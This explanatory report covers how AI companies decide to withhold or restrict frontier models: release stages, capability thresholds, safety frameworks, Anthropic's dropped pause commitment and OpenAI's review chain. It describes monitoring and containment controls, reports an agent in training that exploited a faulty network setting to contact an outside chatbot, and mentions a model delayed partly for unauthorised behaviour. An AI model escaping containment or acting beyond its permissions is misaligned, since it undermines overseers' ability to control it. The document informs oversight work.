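# How AI companies decide that a model is too powerful to release

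## What does it mean to hold back an AI model as too powerful?

A hold on an AI model is a decision to delay or restrict its release until it passes stated checks, or to cancel the release. In 2026 three leading AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, withheld new models from the public or restricted access to them on safety grounds. They acted mainly under their own policies, which set out the capabilities at which a developer must add protections or withhold a model.

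The policies apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability at the time. A general-purpose model can write text and computer code, analyse images and, when its developer connects it to tools such as a web browser, carry out long tasks with little supervision. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The frontier moves quickly. In 2019 OpenAI was worried about GPT-2, which wrote plausible paragraphs. By 2026 it was worried about Astra, which, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them.

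### From training to the public

Developers train a model in two main steps. In pre-training, they feed it billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine it for particular uses. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how strongly the parts of the model affect one another. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. After training, a model goes through up to five stages before it reaches the public.

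| Stage | Who can use the model | What the company can still undo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research use | The teams that train and test it | It can stop the tests or the training |
| Internal deployment | The company's own staff and systems | It can cut off access, but not reverse what the model has already done |
| Limited release | Users whom the company, or a government, has selected | It can withdraw access from a known list of users |
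| General release | The public, or any paying customer | It can switch off the service, but users keep what they have already obtained |
| Publication of the weights | Anyone who downloads them | Nothing |

A company can hold back a model at any of these points. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the training of its latest model (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). On the same day, it announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). OpenAI stopped its own staff from using a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, then restored limited access, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon only to vetted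 cybersecurity experts, then announced access for everyone on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). A model can also be at two stages at once. OpenAI planned a broad release of Astra but kept its most advanced cybersecurity features for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

A company can usually withdraw a model after general release, because it keeps the weights on computers it controls and customers reach the model over the internet. In June 2026 the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models that were already public, as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. But withdrawal doesn't undo everything, because other developers may already have trained smaller models on the withdrawn model's answers, a method called distillation.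 Bengio and colleagues note that distillation can spread advanced abilities even when the stronger model's weights stay private.

A company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them. Users can run their own copies unmonitored and remove protections more easily. OpenAI indefinitely postponed an open-weight model in July 2025, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back", as quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

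### Why ability can be a reason to refuse

A frontier model can cause worry because it works too well, whereas companies normally delay a product because it does not work well enough. Many of the model's most useful skills are dual-use, meaning they help both people who defend a system and people who attack it. The clearest example is software security, where repairing a flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first. In July 2026 Google introduced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model built for software security. Quartz (2026) reported that in a test on V8, a program that runs JavaScript code, the model found 55 confirmed vulnerabilities, including ten that no other model in the comparison found. V8's maintainers could use that list to make repairs, but an attacker who got it before them could use it to break in. Google's security staff cited the dual-use problem when they explained how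 they were releasing the model, and said they wanted to give defenders a head start.

Dual use is a much bigger problem under general release because the company cannot choose every user. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, and a request to find a weakness in a program looks much the same whoever sends it. The company can train its model to refuse suspicious requests and can filter inputs and outputs, but users sometimes still get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Because the company can't be sure who is asking or whether the model will refuse, it has to consider what its worst users could do with the model.

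A model's ability does no harm by itself. A person who wants a biological weapon needs materials as well as instructions, and Bengio and colleagues say it remains difficult to assess how much the need for materials still holds people back. Companies can also hold back a model for reasons other than its ability. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because of unauthorised behaviour. Such behaviour is a matter of propensity, which means how often a model tends to act in a certain way when nothing forces it to.

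The companies' policies cover much the same dangers. Most include help with biological and chemical weapons, and most include cyberattacks. Many also include AI that speeds up AI research, because a model that does its developers' work could improve later models faster than the company can test them. Some add AI systems operating outside human control, with no clear way for people to regain it. Bengio and colleagues note that the policies put less emphasis on unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery. A model can therefore do a good deal of harm without counting as "too powerful" under these policies, which are mostly about catastrophes.

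### The basic terms

Suppose a company fears that its next model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. It needs to describe a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it must add safeguards or hold the model back. Here the threshold might be giving a novice meaningful help in making the weapon. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a capable model, such as a filter that blocks questions about making a virus more infectious. The company lists its thresholds, tests, safeguards and decision-makers in a published policy called a safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

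The risk that remains once safeguards are in place is called residual risk, such as the chance that a patient user gets past the filter. To justify a release, the company may write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, the company might argue that the model is fit for general release because specialists spent weeks trying to get past the filter and failed.

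Bengio and colleagues found that frameworks commonly have the company test a model's abilities before adding safeguards, then analyse the residual risk or make a safety case afterwards. A model can therefore cross a capability threshold and still be released. OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Two days later it released the model broadly with stronger protections, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes. In practice, whether a model is "too powerful to release" depends on both its abilities and the protections the company has ready.

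### Who sets the limit

The company writes these thresholds, its own staff judge whether a model has reached them, and the company can change them. In August 2026, OpenAI's staff concluded from several days of internal tests and expert assessments that they could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI published that conclusion and the precautions it had chosen the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Bengio and colleagues note that several developers updated their frameworks in 2025 and added sections on dangers such as harmful manipulation.

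Risk managers in aviation and nuclear power work with explicit numerical limits. Bengio and colleagues found that AI safety frameworks typically lack them. A threshold expressed in words leaves more to the judgement of whoever applies it. When they wrote, there was also no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release, and no standardised external audit of whether companies follow their frameworks. They cite a study which found that companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

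Law plays some part. The European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 require developers to share certain information about risks, and California's law also sets transparency requirements for the frameworks. Governments can also press a company directly. In 2026, OpenAI postponed its GPT-5.6 models for some weeks after US officials raised cybersecurity concerns (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

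### GPT-2 and the move to written rules

Companies were holding back models before any of these frameworks existed. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but declined to publish its largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Synced (2019) reported that OpenAI feared people would misuse it, for example to generate fake news stories. OpenAI first published a version with 124 million parameters, then versions with 355 million and 774 million, and released the full model on 5 November 2019.

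OpenAI explained this method, called staged release, in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Larger models worried OpenAI more because they tended to write more coherently. Releasing them in stages gave its researchers time to analyse the risks and use what they learned from a small model to decide about the next, according to the passage that VentureBeat quoted. In August OpenAI wrote that it planned to publish the largest version within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change this.

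OpenAI released the full model after nine months and reported no strong evidence of misuse, though there had been some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. Partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone.

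It is hard to say whether the caution was justified, because the lack of visible misuse is equally consistent with staging having worked and with GPT-2 never having been very dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats and that determined people could build such a model themselves. Other developers had released larger language models before November, but OpenAI kept to its schedule, partly to give the field a complete test case of a staged release.

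Opinion at the time was mixed. Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the decision was useful as practice, because researchers would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes work and somebody had to create them. That narrower claim has held up well. Bengio and colleagues now list staged release among the standard ways to reduce risk from general-purpose AI.

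The GPT-2 decision was a one-off judgement. OpenAI had said what kind of news might change its plan, but not how much misuse would be too much. From 2023 several companies began writing such conditions down in advance, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. These documents centre on if-then commitments, under which the company must do Y if a model can do X. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer will strengthen its security, control who uses the model and how, and monitor its use in real time.

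The practice spread by voluntary agreement. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish frameworks for their most capable models, and 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. The frameworks differ in how often a company must test its models and in what it must do when one crosses a threshold. Some provide for deleting the weights, and others only for pausing development. In 2025 several developers applied heightened safeguards to new models as a precaution, because they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a threshold.

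## Where do the companies draw the line?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta define most of their thresholds by what a person could do with a model, or what the model could do unaided. Crossing one usually requires the company to add protections before releasing the model, and some frameworks also require it to stop development until those protections are in place.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological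 weapons as subjects for further research and handles persuasion outside the framework.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns automated research, and one concerns misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

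Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It also sets lower alert thresholds, so that staff can see from test results when a model is getting close. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Meta's framework of February 2025 covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Under it, Meta does not release a model that reaches the "high" level and stops developing one that reaches the "critical" level.

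| Company and level | Risk area | Ability described | Security | Release | Further development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, High | Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Controls at OpenAI's High standard | Only with safeguards against misuse | May continue |
| OpenAI, High | Cyberattack | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks | Controls at the High standard | Only with safeguards against misuse | May continue, but large-scale internal use needs safeguards against misalignment |
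| OpenAI, High | AI self-improvement | Equals a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Controls at the High standard | Only once OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risk | May continue |
| OpenAI, Critical | All three areas | Enables new kinds of weapon or attack, or fully automates AI research | A Critical standard, which OpenAI had yet to write in 2025 | Only once OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risk | Halt until OpenAI has written the standard |
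| Anthropic | Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use them | At least the current controls | Filters, user vetting and continual testing | No required halt |
| Anthropic | New chemical or biological weapons | Replaces a scarce world-class specialist | At least the current controls | The same protections over more kinds of use | No required halt |
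| Anthropic | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | No separate requirement | A public report on the model's abilities, tendencies and monitoring | No required halt |
| Anthropic | Automated research | Replaces all of Anthropic's researchers, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Ambitious research projects on security | An externally reviewed public report | Full logging of critical development work; delay only in certain competitive situations |
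| Google DeepMind, critical capability level | Weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, AI research | Adds to expected harm on a severe scale, or greatly speeds up or automates AI research | A recommended security level | Only after review of a safety case | Large-scale internal use needs a safety case at the AI research levels |
| Meta, high | Cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons | Gives significant help towards a catastrophe without making it possible | Access for a core research team | None | May continue, to reduce the risk |
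| Meta, critical | The same | Makes a catastrophe possible that would not otherwise be | Access for a few experts | None | Stop |

### Cyberattack, phrase by phrase

Whether a model crosses a cyberattack threshold depends heavily on the wording. A model crosses OpenAI's High threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Skilled labour is one such bottleneck, because the number of capable people in a criminal gang limits how many companies it can attack. OpenAI gives two examples of removing a bottleneck. A model could automate a whole operation, from the break-in to the final aim, against "reasonably hardened" targets, which are systems with sound but not exceptional defences. Or it could automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real attacks. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber found 55 flaws in V8, but the second example requires exploiting flaws as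 well as finding them, so a list of flaws alone would meet only half of it.

The Critical threshold is about zero-day exploits. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and an exploit is a working way to use it. A model crosses the threshold if, with no person guiding it, it can find such flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build functional exploits of every severity. Each condition excludes something:

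- The exploits must be functional, so a plausible description of an attack is not enough.
- The systems must be real and well defended, which excludes practice targets.
- There must be many of them, which excludes a single lucky find.
- The model must work alone, although OpenAI judges it with tools attached.

A model can also reach Critical by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when a user gives it only a broad goal, such as shutting down a company's network. OpenAI doesn't specify how many critical systems count as "many". The main examples it published when it rated Astra Critical involved browser software and an operating system, so its staff had to judge how far those results applied to other critical systems.

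OpenAI wrote a second document with cyber thresholds, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. Its top tier repeats the Critical wording almost exactly. Its middle tier resembles High but adds that the model must give "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". The document also covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

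Meta's 2025 wording describes outcomes, such as the fully automated compromise of a corporate network that follows best practices like keeping all its software up to date. Another is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them. Under that last condition, whether a model crosses the line can depend on how fast defenders work. Meta also includes large-scale fraud, which the other companies' cyber thresholds do not mention.

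Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold is broader. A model crosses it if it helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. A model that made ordinary attackers much more productive could qualify, even if it couldn't work alone or find any zero-days. One that found remarkable exploits might not qualify if it helped defenders as much as attackers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no threshold for cyberattacks. Earlier versions listed cyber operations as a capability to assess, though never as a formal category, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic removed those references in February 2026 without explaining why. Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to think a catastrophe caused by cyberattacks is unlikely. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework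 for its legal duties. Under the policy itself, a model as good at hacking as Astra would not cross a threshold through that skill alone, although the skill could make sabotage by a misaligned model more plausible.

### Choices in the wording

A threshold can describe an absolute ability or an uplift, meaning the help a model adds to what people could already do. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack describes an absolute ability, while its High threshold for biology describes an uplift over unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The fixed date matters because, if OpenAI compared each model with the one before, a series of small improvements could take the public from no help to a great deal of help without any one model crossing the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons also uses a fixed baseline, an imagined world with only the best AI models of 2023.

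The companies must also decide whom a model would have to help to cross a threshold. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns helping novices, meaning people with a basic relevant technical background, create known threats. Part of its Critical threshold concerns helping experts develop something as dangerous as the worst known pathogens. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons similarly concerns help for people such as science undergraduates. For new weapons, it considers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and a model crosses the threshold if it can replace one of the few hundred specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit. Helping novices increases the number of people who could attempt an attack, and helping experts makes the worst possible attack worse, but a model can do either without the other.

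Companies also differ on whether they judge a model before or after adding safeguards. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, gives it the best available tools, and considers safeguards separately. Meta includes safeguards in its rating, because a model reaches the critical level only if Meta can't reduce the risk in the planned setting. A well-protected model could therefore rate Critical at OpenAI but lower at Meta, even if both companies agreed on what it could do. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on how a model is used. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, so Anthropic could bring an unchanged model closer to the threshold by giving it more responsibility.

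The burden of proof matters as much as how the line is described. Weak testing favours release if a company acts only once it knows that a model can do something dangerous, but counts against release if the company acts whenever it cannot rule that out. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over the line because it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence, as it did with Astra in August 2026. It has good reason to be cautious, since it regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what users may eventually get from a model. But OpenAI says it has done this "out of an abundance of caution", which is weaker than a rule requiring it.

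Anthropic considers its threshold for AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes that the pace of AI progress has doubled, or expects it to double, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the change and further acceleration looks likely. A forecast can therefore be enough. In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient, a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, which gives a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18.

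OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is harder to reach on this measure. Models would have to improve by a full generation in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI also counts a superhuman AI researcher as Critical, even if progress has not yet reached that pace.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in a filing on 10 November that it had met its automated research threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In a document dated the day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the first is about where Anthropic's research is heading and the second is about a single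 model. But outsiders can't check a forecast about unreleased models the way they might check a test result.

### When a company can relax its own rule

OpenAI can lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. OpenAI reasons that such a release raises the danger to everyone and limits how much its own safeguards can reduce that danger. It must first rigorously confirm that such a release has happened, then judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

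If a competitor released an unfiltered model that helped novices make a known pathogen, OpenAI could loosen its own filter but not remove it. The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the competitor is weak here, because almost any filter is better than none. The condition on overall risk is stronger, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition. Even when OpenAI doesn't use this clause, its safety staff consider other companies' models when they assess a release.

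OpenAI also controls how long a halt at the Critical level lasts, because development can resume once it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. In April 2025 it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. When it could not rule out that Astra had reached it, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements. It had still not updated the framework on 18 August 2026, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). An earlier critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities, and judged the framework not "much of a commitment".

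A company can also rewrite the threshold. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, revising the threshold for new weapons in May and the one for automated research in July. Under the July revision, AI tools that greatly speed up research do not cross the threshold if other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace level. Anthropic published its reason with the change: it wants the threshold to capture the start of a dramatic acceleration.

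### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

The largest rewrite, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, came on 24 February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels" (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). That implied Anthropic would pause if its protections fell behind its models. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

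The change mainly affects future models. Anthropic kept its existing protections, including filters and controls against theft. But it now only recommends that the industry meet a stricter standard, designed to stop government hackers from stealing a model's weights, and that developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely.

Anthropic gives a collective action problem as its reason. It argues that the danger to society depends on every developer, so if one paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. The paused company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Williams and Freund also report the justification that the old policy gave Anthropic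 a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would trigger very costly measures or even a pause.

Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with promises that depend on its competitors' progress and protections. The promises cover "highly capable" models, which are those past the automated research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It can stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will delay until it can match them. It doesn't promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation it rewrote the policy for. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

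Williams and Freund object that the commitment to pause discouraged the release of a model without adequate protections, because breaking it would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention. They add that an actual pause would have been a credible warning and might have prompted governments and other companies to act. They doubt that a report admitting high risk while defending release would get the same reaction. They also argue that if no company can solve the problem alone, as Anthropic reasons, then Anthropic should push harder for regulation, and they think its efforts so far have fallen short.

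They nevertheless ended up more positive than they began. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy contained an escape clause. At first the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", but from the second version it applied if any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. They preferred an honest account of the constraints to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They also welcomed the new regular risk reports and public list of safety goals, but noted that Anthropic still largely assesses itself.

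The old policy's escape clause weakens the charge that Anthropic abandoned a firm promise, but the new policy still makes it easier to release a high-risk model. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to invoke an exception publicly, or at least explain why it was not pausing. Now it can release a model whose risks it considers high without breaking the policy, provided that it explains its reasoning and obtains the required approvals.

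### How the frameworks compare with other industries

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. It adapts the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, following an earlier scheme led by co-author Siméon Campos. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and how it governs those decisions.

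Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices in the group would have scored 54 per cent, so most could improve a lot by copying one another, especially in governance, where the median was 20 per cent and the combined best practice reached 75. In risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds, even the combined best practice reached only 39 per cent.

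All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers not yet identified, and their plans for preventing loss of control were mainly directions for research. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero, although Anthropic scored 75 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often wrote "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps such as pausing development. They warned that clauses measuring risk against competitors could let standards slip across the industry over time.

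The scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. A careless company with a detailed policy would outscore a careful one with a vague policy. The benchmark is also demanding, because aviation and nuclear power have had decades to learn from accidents. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent predates the February 2026 revision of its policy, so it doesn't reflect that change.

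Vague wording also makes the frameworks harder to enforce. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A regulator would find it hard to prove that a company had broken a promise to act "as appropriate".

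## Who inside the company decides, and by what steps?

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision to release a model. Staff test the model first, an internal group advises on the results, and the Board can reverse the decision. OpenAI set out this procedure in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026. The reviews OpenAI described that November still involved the same advisory group and board committee.

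Suppose OpenAI is training a model that writes software unusually well, and its researchers suspect that it will also be good at cyberattacks.

### While the model is still in training

The first formal review may come well before training ends. If OpenAI forecasts that a model could pose a severe risk during development, it reviews a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. It also approves the company's accounts of how a model could cause severe harm, which are the basis for the thresholds.

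OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. To move to the next stage, the model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group can examine the decision at each stage, and a committee of the Board oversees the process. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the stages in detail.

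During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't think it can yet count on a model's training to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without an internet connection and monitors everything they do. If the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, they alert security staff and stop the job automatically. Staff can also order a stop through a central system called Control Room, which cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds.

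These controls are strict partly because researchers may work with models on a larger scale than customers do, and nobody can check each action when thousands of agents are at work. Agents are models that carry out tasks by themselves using tools. OpenAI gave the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics.

On 20 September 2026, an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the job. A 35-second stop is of limited use if people need hours to decide on it, so this delay is a good argument for the automatic stop.

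In September, OpenAI also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presents full safety cases as a goal, and the company was still working on a framework for them.

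### When staff start using it

If the hypothetical model passes its first review, employees can start using it for ordinary work. The model then has access to the internet, OpenAI's internal messages, its source code and parts of its infrastructure. OpenAI considers this a large change in risk because a mistake could directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its models.

Before allowing this, staff test whether the model follows its developers' intentions and whether monitors can track what it is doing. They look for particular failures, such as getting around a security restriction, and recreate past coding sessions by OpenAI employees to see how the new model would behave. OpenAI also applies the filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public, and by default a separate system reviews risky actions in its coding tool.

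Internal use then provides evidence for the release decision. Staff review the monitoring alerts from this stage to see whether the model's behaviour has changed. For the most capable models, OpenAI also brings in outside testers before release.

### The capabilities report

Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests before release. For each test, OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a capability threshold. Staff then write a Capabilities Report, which includes the results and anything that might affect how to interpret them, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group.

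The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, or conclude that it hasn't and recommend no further action. It can also ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive, such as weeks of work by expert attackers or a study by outside specialists. The group doesn't have to follow the test scores, because it also considers the quality of the tests and any other evidence.

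OpenAI introduced this division of labour because it was releasing models more often. Automated tests are quick to repeat, and the slower studies check their results. But if the hypothetical model scores below the chosen levels, the group can stop there, before any expert has tried to use the model to attack a system. If a level is set too high, a dangerous model could therefore pass at the first step.

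### The safeguards report

If the group instead rates the model High for cyberattack, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm after release, the protections against each, and the evidence that those protections work. It must also include an estimate of the remaining risk and any notable limits of the evidence.

OpenAI considers malicious users separately from a misaligned model. A criminal might split an attack into harmless-looking requests, so staff would need to show that filters or account monitoring could catch the pattern. A misaligned model might attack a system nobody asked it to touch. Staff might guard against this with restricted permissions or a second AI system that supervises the model's actions.

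Staff can start work on safeguards before the group has formally rated the model, if the model looks likely to cross a threshold. They can also save time by reusing safeguards from earlier releases, and OpenAI expects most releases to need few new ones. But a filter that worked for last year's model may fail on a new model, because users have more to gain by getting past it.

After reading the report, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient. In that last case, it can recommend stronger protections or different conditions, such as access for fewer people. OpenAI asks the group to keep further steps "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, so the group will usually prefer a narrow fix to a long delay. It can also handle a report urgently if a severe risk develops quickly.

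OpenAI's second framework, which it wrote to meet its legal duties, makes approval conditional. OpenAI must document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. For models under the EU's AI Act, further training that materially changes the model's abilities, or a serious incident, could require a new assessment. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

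### The decision and the Board

The recommendation goes to OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or a designated person. Leadership decides whether to release the model and accept the residual risk. It also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, who serve renewable one-year terms, and the chair, who makes any final decisions within the group. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot block a release, or "filibuster" in the framework's wording, by withholding its advice.

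The Board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions and require reports from leadership. The Board can then reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 and later described its role as overseeing major releases (OpenAI, 2025). In September 2024, OpenAI said the committee and the full Board could delay a release until the company had addressed their safety concerns. It also promised the full Board periodic briefings on safety and security.

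However, the framework does not require the Board's approval for release. If the Board does nothing, leadership's decision stands. The timing of the Board's review is therefore very important, because reversing the decision after general release can't undo all of the release's effects.

In the European Union, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited also oversee risks from the most capable models. OpenAI's legal framework gives them this duty but does not specify whether they can stop a release that the American leadership has approved.

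OpenAI then publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. For major releases, it promises to disclose what it tested, the results and its reasons for releasing the model, though it may redact details to protect safety or trade secrets. A separate process covers later incidents. Any employee can propose disclosing one, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about whether to publish.

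These decisions depend on the staff who assess the dangers, and reports conflict on how OpenAI organises them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams handle particular dangers, and OpenAI said that its leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin objected that no single team now had an overview of the risks. Jain and the Safety Advisory Group could still assemble one, but they would depend on separate teams to notice when dangers combine, such as when a model good at hacking also tends to ignore its limits.

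### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind divide the job

Anthropic gives one safety official a direct say in the decision. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the capability report went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They decided together whether Anthropic had shown that the model was unlikely to have reached a threshold. The officer also approved decisions about training and release, and received employees' reports of possible violations.

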